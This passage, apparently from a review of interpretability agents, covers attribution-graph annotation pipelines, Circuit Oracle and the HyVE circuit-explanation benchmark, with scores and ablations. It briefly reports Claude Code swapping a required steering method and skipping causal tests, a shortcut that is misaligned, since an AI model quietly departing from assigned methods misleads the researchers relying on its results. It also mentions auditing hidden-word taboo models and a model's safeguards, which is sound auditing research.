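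An agent that could steer would probably close part of the remaining gap. Tan and colleagues calculated that keeping the best of each agent's three submissions for every task would have raised Grok 4.6's score from 31.47 to 46.00 and Sonnet 5's from 29.66 to 42.94. This overstates the agents' performance because it uses the test score to choose the submission, but it suggests that they had often found a better feature and had no way to recognise it. The list of tokens that a feature promotes would also have given them some evidence about its effect on the output.

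### When a stronger effect breaks the output

In the task on real estate listings, Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected feature 84434 because it also responded a little to advertisements for other things, and submitted the more selective feature 17219. Kimi K3 accepted 84434 despite this because it covered more kinds of listing. On the hidden texts, 84434 had the higher AUROC, 1.000 against 0.917. A feature can respond to every control and still get a perfect AUROC, as long as every real listing activates it more strongly than any control does.

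Both features raised the concept rating far more than the reference did, by 0.94 (84434) and 0.90 (17219) of the full scale compared with 0.39. But 52.5% of the answers with feature 84434 were broken or severely repetitive, as were 32.5% of those with feature 17219. The filter on five practice prompts had not prevented this. GPT-4o also rated how well each answer still did what the instruction asked, again from 0 to 4. The answers averaged 1.1 with each agent's feature, which means they barely addressed the request, and 0.5 with the reference.

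The steering score leaves these ratings out, so an answer about photosynthesis that turns into an advertisement for a house counts as a complete success. This is reasonable for testing whether a direction can produce a concept, but someone who wants a feature for adjusting a model's behaviour would rank the candidates differently and would need to know how each one performs at several steering strengths.

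## Reading an attribution graph to answer a question

An attribution graph shows an auditor which features the model used on a particular prompt and how one led to the next. Finding a feature for Portuguese shows only that the model represents Portuguese somewhere. But somebody has to interpret the graph's hundreds of unlabelled nodes and the connections between them.

### The job by hand

Gemma-2-2B completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose we want to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or goes directly from Dallas to Austin. A person would answer this in five steps.

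1. Prune the graph. For this prompt, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, kept 42 features.
2. Label the features. For each one, the person reads the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. One feature may respond to Dallas, another to mentions of Texas, and a third may make "Austin" more likely.
3. Group them into supernodes. Ten features that all respond to Texas become one box called "Texas".
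4. State a mechanism. The person usually starts at the output and follows the strongest edges backwards, and might arrive at "Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas together with 'capital' leads to Austin".
5. Test it by intervention. If the model relies on the state, suppressing the Texas group in the real model should make "Austin" less likely. The site Neuronpedia lets users steer whole supernodes for this purpose.

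Annotating one graph in this way takes one to two hours. A program has always done the pruning, and three fixed pipelines now do the labelling and grouping. Their developers have added interventions to check the groups. These are pipelines rather than agents because the program sets the order of the steps and calls a language model only to write probe texts, write descriptions or sort features into groups. None of them takes a question as input. An agent is still needed to state the mechanism and decide which test would confirm or refute it.

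### Replacement and completeness

A summary of a graph is limited by how much of the computation it covers, and Neuronpedia reports two scores for this. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

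Suppose the output gets 0.5 of its input from feature A, 0.3 from feature B and 0.2 from an error node. A gets 0.8 of its input from tokens and 0.2 from another error node, while B gets all of its input from tokens. Then

$$\text{replacement} = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.7,$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.3} = 0.83 .$$

The completeness score is higher because it counts A as mostly explained. The replacement score is stricter because every error on the way back to the tokens reduces it.

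When a person keeps only some of the features, the discarded ones count as errors in the scores. If the summary leaves out B, replacement falls to 0.4 and completeness to 0.6. But neither score depends on how the remaining features are grouped or labeled. Someone could keep the right features, put "Dallas" and "capital" in the same box, and label it "weather" without changing either score.

### Probe prompting

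*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) labels a graph's features by how they behave on a few new texts. The method runs on Gemma-2-2B-it with cross-layer transcoders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the prompt, lists the concepts likely to matter (Dallas, Texas, capital) and writes a short probe text for each, such as "entity: A city in Texas, USA is Dallas." A person checks the list. The program then measures each selected feature's activation on every probe and records where it peaks.

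The program uses fixed rules to turn these records into labels. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes counts as a detector for that word. A feature from layer 7 or later that usually peaks on a connecting word such as "is" counts as promoting the next word, so a peak on the "is" before "Austin" yields the label "Say (Austin)". A feature whose activation spreads across many tokens counts as a relationship feature. The program then merges features with the same type and name.

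Probe prompting can produce better labels than one-pass explanations. Neuronpedia labeled one feature in the Dallas graph "AssemblyCulture", while probe prompting labeled it "(texas) related", and the feature's strongest activating text was a Texas government document. But probe prompting can only take names from words in the probes or the prompt, so it would probably label a cattle ranching feature that also responds to Texas as "Texas". Its rules also depend on a list of English connecting words, and the pipeline failed to form any valid groups for a French prompt about the opposite of "petit" until Birardi added French probes.

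Across five prompts, the labelled subgraphs averaged 0.54 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the full graphs. The two prompts about state capitals, one using Dallas and one using Oakland, both scored 0.57 and 0.83. The summary of *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about the project, gives a replacement score of 0.53 for these two, which doesn't match the post's table. The scores measure which features the pipeline kept, not how it grouped them. They hardly changed when Birardi uploaded the same features in three different groupings, including two made by standard clustering methods.

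To compare the groupings themselves, Birardi measured how often the features in a group peak on the same token. Probe prompting scored 0.425, and clustering by cosine similarity scored 0.183. This is weak evidence for probe prompting, because its rules sort features by where they peak, which nearly guarantees a higher score.

A 2026 revision, written with Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI's Delphi pipeline, uses a much better test. If the groups labelled "Indiana" and "Minnesota" represent those states, swapping one for the other should change the answer to match. On a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, the researchers multiplied the activations in the Indiana groups by −2 and those in the Minnesota groups by 20. The model's next token changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the beginning of "St. Paul".

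They ran these swaps in four domains and compared them with swaps that used random sets of features. Each random set had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled group and contained no features from any labelled group. The labelled groups produced more successful swaps in all four domains, but they succeeded in a majority of cases only for states and books.

In three of the four domains, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. A drop in the probability of "Indianapolis" would therefore have been no evidence for the label "Indiana", because disturbing that many features of any kind lowers it. Unlike the random sets, the labelled groups steered the model to a particular new answer. An agent testing a mechanism should prefer tests where the hypothesis predicts what the answer will change to.

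Birardi and Paulo also found that a steering multiplier of 20, a common default for single features, was a poor choice for groups. Most of the successful swaps came at multipliers near 2.4 or 6.9. Steering only the state and answer groups, without the city groups, raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points.

### ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that the usual evidence about a feature is too local. The activating texts show which token the feature is active on, and the promoted tokens show its immediate effect on the output at that position. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain an MLP neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Early neurons also tend to affect the output at later positions. More than half of the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position.

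ADAG, which runs without human help apart from a few settings, therefore describes each neuron with an attribution profile. The profile has two parts for each prompt. For a neuron with activation $m$, an input token with vector $x^{(i)}$, and a candidate next token with logit $y_j$, they are

$$\text{input}_i = x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{(i)}}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m \, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m} .$$

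The derivative is the rate at which one number changes when another does. If a neuron's activation is 2, and raising it by 1 would raise the logit of "Austin" by 0.4 and lower that of "Houston" by 0.1, its output entries are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 2 × −0.1 = −0.2.

To group neurons, ADAG compares their profiles. Let $a$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input parts on a prompt and $c$ that of their output parts, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the two neurons on that prompt is the harmonic mean

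$$\frac{2ac}{a + c},$$

which ADAG averages over all prompts where both neurons appear. If $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.6$, the similarity is 0.72. If one neuron promotes the tokens that the other suppresses, $c$ is zero and so is the similarity, however alike their inputs are. An ordinary average would still give 0.45. The distinction matters because steering a group of neurons that push in opposite directions does little. When ADAG sorted the neurons into 64 groups, almost no pair within a group had wholly opposite effects on the output, compared with about 10% of pairs under the standard method k-means. The researchers have to choose the number of groups by hand.

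A fine-tuned Llama 8B model then describes the inputs that drive a group, and Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the group's effect on the output. ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the best. A simulator model scores them as in OpenAI's original method, and ADAG uses correlation as the score. Claude Opus 4.6 merges the results into a short label.

People had already built eight supernodes by hand for the Dallas question, so Arora and colleagues could compare ADAG's descriptions with those of an expert who saw the same evidence. On inputs, the language model and the expert scored about the same (0.774 and 0.779). On outputs, the language model scored much higher (0.812 against 0.648). However, it had 20 attempts at each description, and the researchers chose the best using the same score they report. The expert was also writing for a simulator that may handle human phrasing badly, as the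 judge in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study seemed to. On inputs, the expert did better on all three supernodes that promote an answer, such as "say Austin" (0.665 against 0.437).

ADAG then grouped and labelled the neurons from scratch. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Most groups had little effect when the researchers set their neurons to zero, but three stood out:

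- Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. The model still had the state and no longer gave its capital.
- Without "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. The latter is probably the start of Oklahoma City, the capital of a neighbouring state.
- Without a group that suppresses southern capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

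The second result is consistent with the model looking up the state and then its capital. But "Austin" remained the most likely answer without the Dallas–Texas group, so either information about the state also reaches the output another way, or the model also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Removing every group that represents Texas at once would distinguish these explanations, but an agent would have to think of running that experiment.

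Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to give harmful medical advice, and found groups of neurons that affect how often this happens.

### Letting a language model sort the labels

Patel and colleagues wanted to see how far the simplest method would go, so they used GPT-5 mini for every step. It describes each feature from five activating texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, and proposes supernodes. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, assigning each one to a supernode, starting a new supernode, or leaving it out. Finally, it merges duplicate supernodes and drops irrelevant ones. A heavily pruned graph costs about five cents, and one with 585 features costs about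 60 cents.

The groups were tested against 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each supernode, and a judge had to use the description to pick which one of ten features belongs to the supernode and which five of ten texts activate one of its features.

| Groups made by | Right feature out of 10 | Right texts | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
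| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, whole graph | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The texts column is the fairer comparison, and people and GPT-5 mini are level there. The feature test favours the pipeline because it asks whether a feature's description fits a group, and the pipeline forms its groups by reading descriptions, whereas people may have grouped features by their position in the graph. The test also takes its wrong options from the ungrouped features in the same graph. When the pipeline sorts the whole graph, these are the features it judged irrelevant, so they are probably easy to reject.

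The test measures whether groups are easy to recognise, so two people could produce very different groups that both score well. The capitals task tests whether the pipeline finds the groups that matter. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions with a hidden intermediate step, half about US states and half about countries, and looked for a supernode that represented that step. GPT-5 mini produced such a supernode for 97 of the questions. For two others, the pruned graph had suitable features but the pipeline failed to group them. For the last, no suitable features remained after pruning.

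The steering results make it unlikely that GPT-5 mini labels groups "Texas" only because it already associates Dallas with Texas. Setting the intermediate groups to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, including on questions that Gemma had answered incorrectly. Doubling is the better evidence because random disturbance can easily lower the probability of the right answer but should rarely raise it. A stricter test would add many prompts whose graphs contain no intermediate step, to measure how often the pipeline reports one anyway. The 100 questions included only one such case.

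The pipeline did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture known structure. It has no information about which layer or token a feature belongs to, or how the features connect. On the sum 57 + 39, for example, a feature for the first number's last digit and one for the second number's last digit could have similar descriptions, though they have different functions.

When annotating graphs takes little effort, researchers can also look for questions they hadn't thought to ask. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each was, and read the top ten. They found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained many features for rivers and streams, although the text mentions no water. Gemma's longer continuation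 was "Fork of the Flathead River", so the researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler explanation could be that highways often follow rivers and "North Fork" is a common river name, in which case the river features would just be helping to choose the next word.

The three pipelines differ in what they treat as a node and in what evidence they label it from:

| | Probe prompting | ADAG | Patel and colleagues |
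|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Gemma-2-2B-it | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma-2-2B |
| Nodes | Transcoder features | MLP neurons | Transcoder features |
| Evidence for a label | Activations on a few new probe texts | Effects of input tokens on the neuron, and of the neuron on the output | Five activating texts and the promoted tokens |
| Grouping | Fixed rules | Clustering | GPT-5 mini's judgement |
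| Intervention | Swap one entity for another | Set a group to zero | Set the intermediate step to zero or double it |

### Circuit Oracle

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) lets a user ask a question in ordinary language, such as whether spurious features are driving a prediction. A group of agents answers it by multi-hop traversal, reading the attribution graph through tool calls and following its edges from node to node. What the agents find at one node can decide where they look next.

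On the Dallas graph, a traversal might go like this:

1. List the nodes with the strongest edges into "Austin". Suppose they include a feature that promotes capital cities and one that responds to Texas.
2. Look up what activates each of them.
3. Follow the Texas feature back one hop. If its strongest input comes from the token "Dallas", the graph contains the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin.
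4. Return to "Austin" and look for edges from Dallas features that bypass Texas, like the shortcuts that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found. An agent that stopped after the third step would report a clean two-step mechanism and be partly wrong.
5. Suppress the Texas features in the real model and measure what happens to "Austin".

The fourth step shows why it matters in what order an agent reads the graph. A pipeline processes every node, relevant or not, and Patel and colleagues' pipeline read 728,000 tokens to annotate one dense graph. An agent can skip most of the graph, but if it always follows the strongest edge, it can miss the combined effect of many weak edges.

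The agents need no fine-tuning. Tan, Kabir and colleagues specify each task as a "skill", a natural-language prompt together with the tools the task needs, such as one for steering transcoder features. Adapting the system to a new kind of question means writing another skill.

They tested it on three tasks. One is to detect spurious features in the circuit behind a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state to recognise something like toxicity. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces graphs back from a probe's output and suggests what such a feature can look like. One feature in its graphs activates on either/or wording such as "formal or casual" and helps to separate prompts that need reasoning from simple factual ones. A probe that relied on it would be responding partly to a question's phrasing, and would presumably fail on a reasoning problem worded differently.

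In the second task, the agents have to discover the secret word of a "taboo" model, which researchers have trained to give clues to the word without ever stating it (*Activation Oracles*). The third task concerns a model's safeguards. On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle did about as well as or better than specialised methods that don't use the graph.

One general system that matches a specialised method on each of three tasks is useful to anyone who has a new question and no specialised method for it. Matching those methods is weaker evidence that the graph itself helped. A taboo model gives clues, so an agent could often find the hidden word by collecting several and guessing. An agent whose skill includes steering can also learn things by experiment that it did not read from the graph. Giving the same agents the same skills without the graph would separate these contributions.

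Birardi and Paulo use a fixed set of probe texts, all variations on the prompt that contain the concepts of interest. They expect near misses to be more informative, and propose an agent that chooses each probe or intervention based on the last result, within a limited number of actions. The agent would read graphs using the same kind of contrastive test that helped agents explain single features.

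### Limits that come from the graph

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, however well an agent reads it. Birardi compared structurally identical prompts about different entities and found that about 64% of the features carried over. The share was around 80 to 92% in early layers and ranged from zero to about half in late layers. This drop is partly expected, since a feature that promotes "Austin" isn't relevant to a question about California. A claim such as "the model finds the state first" therefore needs evidence from many graphs in which different features play the same role. At five cents a graph, Patel and colleagues' pipeline could annotate 100 graphs for about $5.

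The answer also depends on how the graph is pruned. In one of the three capitals questions that the pipeline failed, pruning had removed the relevant features before the graph reached GPT-5 mini. An agent that can regenerate the graph should do so at several pruning settings and put more trust in the edges that appear in all of them.

Error nodes limit how much of an answer the graph can supply. The full graphs for Birardi's five prompts had replacement scores between 0.63 and 0.73, so about 30% of the influence on the output came through parts of the computation that no feature describes. An agent that follows edges backwards will often end at an error node. It should then report that it can't trace the computation further, but a language model that knows geography can easily fill the gap with what it expects to find there.

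The graph also describes a stand-in for the model, which Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Because its attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why the model attended to "Dallas". Interventions act on the real model, whose attention can change, and Birardi and Paulo suspect this mismatch explains some of their failed swaps. When a predicted effect fails to appear, the agent's hypothesis may be wrong, or the graph may not match the real model.

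Using plain neurons as nodes, as ADAG does, removes some of these problems. Neurons are part of the model, so there is no dictionary to train and no reconstruction error, and Arora and colleagues could repeat the analysis on Qwen3 32B. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, but the same four researchers had earlier found that circuits made of MLP neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Mixed behaviour is also less of a problem here because ADAG describes a neuron only by what it does on the prompts under study. A neuron that responds to both Texas and kitchen appliances can safely be labelled a Texas neuron in a set of questions about capitals. That label would be wrong elsewhere, so an agent can't reuse it on the next question as it could a good feature explanation.

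ADAG's neuron graphs don't show why the model attended to "Dallas" either. ADAG keeps the model's forward computation intact, but it treats the attention patterns as constants when it works backwards. It also drops any neuron that contributes less than 0.5% of the total it traces. It is still unclear whether transcoder features or neurons give better answers. Patel and colleagues have run their annotation pipeline on both for the same 100 capitals questions.

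## Explaining what each part of a known circuit does

An agent that reads an attribution graph has to both find the important nodes and interpret them. Other agents start with a known circuit. Programs now do much of the work of finding circuits by patching or removing connections and keeping the ones that matter. Agents can attempt this too, as in a *WeightBench* (2026) task where they have to find a transformer's induction heads, which copy earlier text, from the weights alone. But finding a circuit's components doesn't explain what each one does, and working that out usually takes a researcher many rounds of guesses and experiments.

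In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can explain what each part of a known circuit does. They built an agent called HyVE (for "hypothesize, validate, explain") and a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench to evaluate it.

### Circuits built from known programs

Khan and colleagues graded explanations on 84 small transformers built from known programs, because the model driving the agent may have memorized published circuits.

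The transformers come from an earlier collection, InterpBench. To make one, a researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations attention heads and MLP layers can compute. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into a transformer that runs it. The compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so InterpBench's developers then train a new transformer to match the compiled one part by part, penalising contributions from parts that should play no role. The new transformer's weights resemble those of an ordinarily trained model, and a map links each variable in the program to the component that computes it.

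One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. It works in two steps:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't. The marks for c, x, a are 0, 1, 0.
2. At each position, average the marks up to that point. This gives 0, then (0 + 1)/2, then (0 + 1 + 0)/3.

In the trained two-layer transformer, the MLP in layer 0 does the marking and head 2 in layer 1 does the averaging.

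Khan and colleagues traced all 163 components in the 84 circuits back to their programs. They wrote a short description of each one's role and gave it one of five labels, which the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, defines roughly as follows:

| Label | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms each position on its own into something other than a yes/no signal | MLP | 72 |
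| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of the current token and signals yes or no | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions as a count, fraction or total | Attention | 32 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

Always answering "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. The agent can also see each component's type from its name. Answering "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every attention head would be right for 104, or 64%, without running any experiments.

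The circuits are also small, with 1.94 components on average and at most ten. They do things like counting, sorting and spotting keywords from a fixed list.

### HyVE step by step

HyVE receives the target model, the list of components and up to five input-output examples, but no description of the task. It works on one component at a time. Khan and colleagues trace how HyVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated the layer-0 MLP of the fraction circuit.

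1. Plan an observation. The agent writes down what it wants to measure, the steps, the data it needs and the pattern it expects. It may not intervene on the model yet.
2. Write and run the code. The agent can call prepared helper functions, write its own code, or mix the two, with up to five attempts. Here it recorded the MLP's output on the tokens x, c, a and b. The output for "x" differed from the others by a distance of about 2.65, while the others differed from each other by only 0.04 to 0.07.
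3. State a hypothesis. It should specify what the component computes, on which tokens, and what it contributes to later parts. The agent proposed that the MLP detects "x" and writes the same yes/no signal at every position.
4. Plan a validation. This time the plan must include an intervention, along with the result to expect if the hypothesis is right. The agent planned to replace the MLP's output on an "x" with its output on another token, and then to do the reverse.
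5. Run the intervention, again with up to five attempts. The two swaps had normalised effects of about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 presumably means that the model behaved exactly as if the token had changed.
6. Give a verdict, which can only be "support" or "refute". If the evidence is ambiguous, the instructions favour "refute". After a refutation, the agent names the claim that failed and returns to step 3 with that information. It gets at most three hypotheses per component, and if none survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.
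7. Label the components. Only now does the agent see the five labels, so they can't influence its hypotheses. It called the MLP an indicator, which is correct.
8. Summarise. The agent describes how information flows through the circuit and infers the task.

The intervention in step 4 is informative because, as with Birardi and Paulo's swaps between states, the hypothesis predicts specific new answers. On the input c, x, a, replacing the MLP's output at the "x" with its output for a token other than "x" should change the marks from 0, 1, 0 to 0, 0, 0, so the model should answer 0, 0, 0. Replacing the MLP's output at the "c" with its output for an "x" should change the marks to 1, 1, 0 and the answers to 1, 1, 2/3.

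Stating the expected result in advance makes it harder for the agent to explain away a failure. Khan and colleagues say the plan also states what would refute the hypothesis, but their published prompt asks only for the result expected if the hypothesis is correct. A general rule treats absent, reversed or inconsistent effects as refutation. The plan doesn't have to say how large an effect must be to count, so the driving model that proposed the hypothesis has some room to decide this after seeing the data.

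One description of the averaging head in the study passed a weak test despite containing an error. It correctly said that the head collects the marks from earlier tokens and computes the running fraction, but added that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens. The head actually attends equally to every token so far. If it attended only to "x" tokens, it would read a mark of 1 and answer 1 at the end of the sequence c, x, a, instead of the correct 1/3.

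The validation plan was to replace the head's output with its average and measure how the damage varied with the fraction. Damage would show that the model needs the head, but not whether the head averages evenly or attends only to "x", since both accounts predict damage. A better test would block the head from attending to the "c" in "c, x", so that its attention shifts to the remaining token. If the head averages evenly, the answer should rise from 1/2 to 1. If it already attends only to "x", the answer shouldn't change.

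### Results with four driving models

Khan and colleagues report four measures. Label accuracy is the share of components with the right label. Description quality is a score of no, half or full credit for how well the agent's description of a component matches the reference. Task accuracy is the share of circuits for which the agent correctly described the whole task. Code success is the share of the agent's code calls that ran without an error.

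GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the descriptions and the tasks, and the lower score counted. On 17 components, these scores agreed well with human ratings that Khan and colleagues combined in the same way. Agreement was 0.76 for descriptions and 0.80 for tasks, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Driving model | Label accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Code success | Cost per circuit |
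|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | own hardware |
| *Guess from component type* | 64% | – | – | – | – |
| *Always "mapper"* | 44% | – | – | – | – |

The label scores are less impressive given that using the component's type alone would score 64%. Claude scored 15 points above that baseline and Qwen only 3. Qwen's descriptions received only a quarter of the available credit, which shows that an agent can choose the right label without understanding the component. Description quality is the better measure of an explanation, and even the best model received less than 60% of the credit.

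Task accuracy has a different weakness, because an agent can often work out the task from the examples without examining the model. A few examples like c, x, a giving 0, 1/2, 1/3 are enough to guess the rule. HyVE's instructions even tell the agent to follow the examples if they conflict with what it found in the components. So Gemini's 83% reflects both skill at reading circuits and skill at guessing rules.

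The researchers also ran each driving model three times on a subset of 31 circuits. Gemini still had the highest task accuracy, at 86%, compared with 72% for Claude and 58% for GPT-5.4. Claude's and GPT-5.4's scores varied by about 4 or 5 points from run to run, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Where the loop breaks down

The agents' first hypotheses mostly followed from what they had observed. One of the researchers rated this from 0 to 2 for each of 17 components. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94, with 16 of 17 hypotheses fully supported. Qwen averaged 1.41 because it often added details it had not observed.

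The validation plans were worse. Two people rated whether each plan would test its hypothesis, again from 0 to 2, and the lower rating counted. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters agreed only moderately on this measure, but two judge models that rated all the plans produced the same ranking.

In one case, the agent planned a weak test of a circuit that flags spam keywords, turning "Hi, offer, free" into "not spam, spam, spam". The circuit's layer-0 MLP checks each word separately. The agent saw that the MLP was strongly active at every position and that a few neurons dominated, and it hypothesised that the MLP detected spam patterns by combining information from earlier words. It planned to patch the MLP's output at the spam words and replace one neuron's activation with its average, expecting performance to fall. A fall would show that the MLP matters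 for detecting spam, which the correct explanation also predicts. The agent could have tested its claim about earlier words by replacing "Hi" with another word and checking whether the MLP's output on "offer" changed.

GPT-5.4 planned best, but only 52% of its code calls ran. The common errors were simple: arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, positions off by one because of the start-of-text token, and results not saved under the required name. Khan and colleagues think that more restrictive helper functions would prevent many of these errors. HyVE runs each call in a fresh process, so a live notebook of the kind Goodfire recommends might also help.

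GPT-5.4 also left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the code failures, but these may be only part of the reason. If each call had an independent 48% chance of failing, five failures in a row would happen less than 3% of the time, so the failures can explain the gap only if they tend to persist across attempts. GPT-5.4's plans were also stricter, and because HyVE counts an ambiguous result as a refutation, a stricter test gives a hypothesis more ways to fail. Claude reached a supported hypothesis most often, but its plans were weaker, and some of its hypotheses may have passed because the tests were easy. The rate at which an agent confirms its hypotheses is therefore a poor measure of how well it investigates.

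HyVE uses the same driving model for every step. A natural variation to test would be planning with GPT-5.4 and coding with Claude, since each was strongest at that step.

Newer models may have fewer of these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a successor to GPT-5.4 that the company calls state-of-the-art in software engineering, and Anthropic has released several Claude models since Sonnet 4.6. No one seems to have published a rerun of HyVE with any of them. Better coding should help GPT-5.4's successors most directly, because GPT-5.4's plans were already good. It's less clear that better coding would fix weak plans, since Claude's code already ran 93% of the time and its plans were still mediocre.

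### What the observation and validation stages contribute

Khan and colleagues removed one stage at a time and repeated the full benchmark. Without observation, the agent had to form its hypothesis from the examples and the list of components before testing it. Without validation, its first hypothesis went straight to labelling. Each cell gives task accuracy, then description quality:

| Driving model | Full HyVE | No observation | No validation |
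|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75%, 0.58 | 57%, 0.50 | 65%, 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83%, 0.59 | 73%, 0.52 | 69%, 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63%, 0.46 | 59%, 0.47 | 60%, 0.45 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25%, 0.25 | 23%, 0.21 | 24%, 0.24 |

Task accuracy fell in every case, but fell by a lot only for Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.4 lost 3 or 4 points, about as much as its score varied between repeated runs. GPT-5.4 may have gained little from validation because so much of its code failed.

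Validation, the most laborious part of the work, improved description quality by at most 0.07. The gain is small partly because the benchmark gives a correct first guess the same score whether or not the agent tested it. Khan and colleagues stress that nobody should accept an untested explanation just because it happens to match the reference, and outside a benchmark there is no reference to check against.

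Both ablations left the agent with some access to the target model. A version with neither stage would show how well a driving model can do with only the examples and component names, and its score would be a better baseline than chance.

### An imposed workflow or a free coding agent

HyVE requires the agent to observe, hypothesise and intervene in that order. To test whether this order helps, Khan and colleagues gave the same information to Claude Code, which could work in any way, on the subset of 31 circuits with 55 components. Both systems used Sonnet 4.6.

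HyVE and Claude Code tied on task accuracy at 76.7%. HyVE did better on labels and descriptions, and 94% of its code calls ran, compared with 69% for Claude Code. They differed more in the evidence they collected. Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

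Claude Code matched HyVE on task accuracy while running causal tests on about half as many circuits, which strengthens the suspicion that this measure mostly reflects how well an agent guesses the rule. Skipping the tests is also rational if the only goal is to describe the task correctly, since a test that confirms the obvious answer adds work and changes nothing. An auditor who needs to know whether a component causes a behaviour would have to require the test explicitly.

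Requiring an intervention in the prompt might be enough, or the surrounding program might have to enforce it. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) studied a similar choice for agents that debug software. In its system, the program around the agent stores each piece of evidence and allows a verdict only when the agent has met the task's requirements. Across four models, this generally made the agent better at judging patches and locating faults. A comparison with a matching prompt template suggested that better instructions alone would not have been enough, because the stored record accounted for most of the gain in locating faults. The gains were largest where the plain agent struggled and small where Claude Opus 4.8 already did well. If the same holds for circuits, an imposed workflow will improve answers less as models get stronger, but it would still guarantee that the agent ran the intervention.

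A specialised system can also do worse than a general one. *Mechanist* (2026) compared its own interpretability agent with Claude Code and with AI Scientist, a system built for autonomous research. AI Scientist came last, mainly because missing software and unusual file layouts used up its fixed budget before it could finish an experiment. Claude Code handled those problems better but took scientific shortcuts. In one steering experiment, it replaced the required method, Recursive Feature Machines, with a different one. It also steered at a fixed strength, while Mechanist chose the strength using held-out data. A workflow is therefore most useful when it contains knowledge that the model running it lacks or doesn't apply.

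### Addition in Llama-3-8B

The 84 transformers have known programs but perform only trivial tasks. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit from a real language model, Llama-3-8B, which can answer prompts such as "12+30+45=" in a single step.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, had found where this computation happens. To test how long each number could go without information about the others, they replaced a token's state with its average over many prompts that had the same token in the same place and different numbers elsewhere. The state of "30" then still represents a 30 in a three-number sum but contains no information about the 12. Llama could still do the sums with this replacement through its first 15 layers. They then restricted attention in the remaining layers and found that the last token needs to read the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16, after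 which it can finish the sum alone. This reduced model correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. So Llama can move all three numbers to the last token and add them there, without first adding 12 and 30 at the "30" token.

Mamidanna and colleagues didn't say what each component does, so Khan and colleagues worked out reference roles for ten components by running interventions on 99 sums that Llama answers correctly. They deliberately included four components that look important but aren't. In the table, A, B and C are the three numbers in each sum, in order.

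| Component | Reference role | Accuracy when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | Moves A to the last token | 19% |
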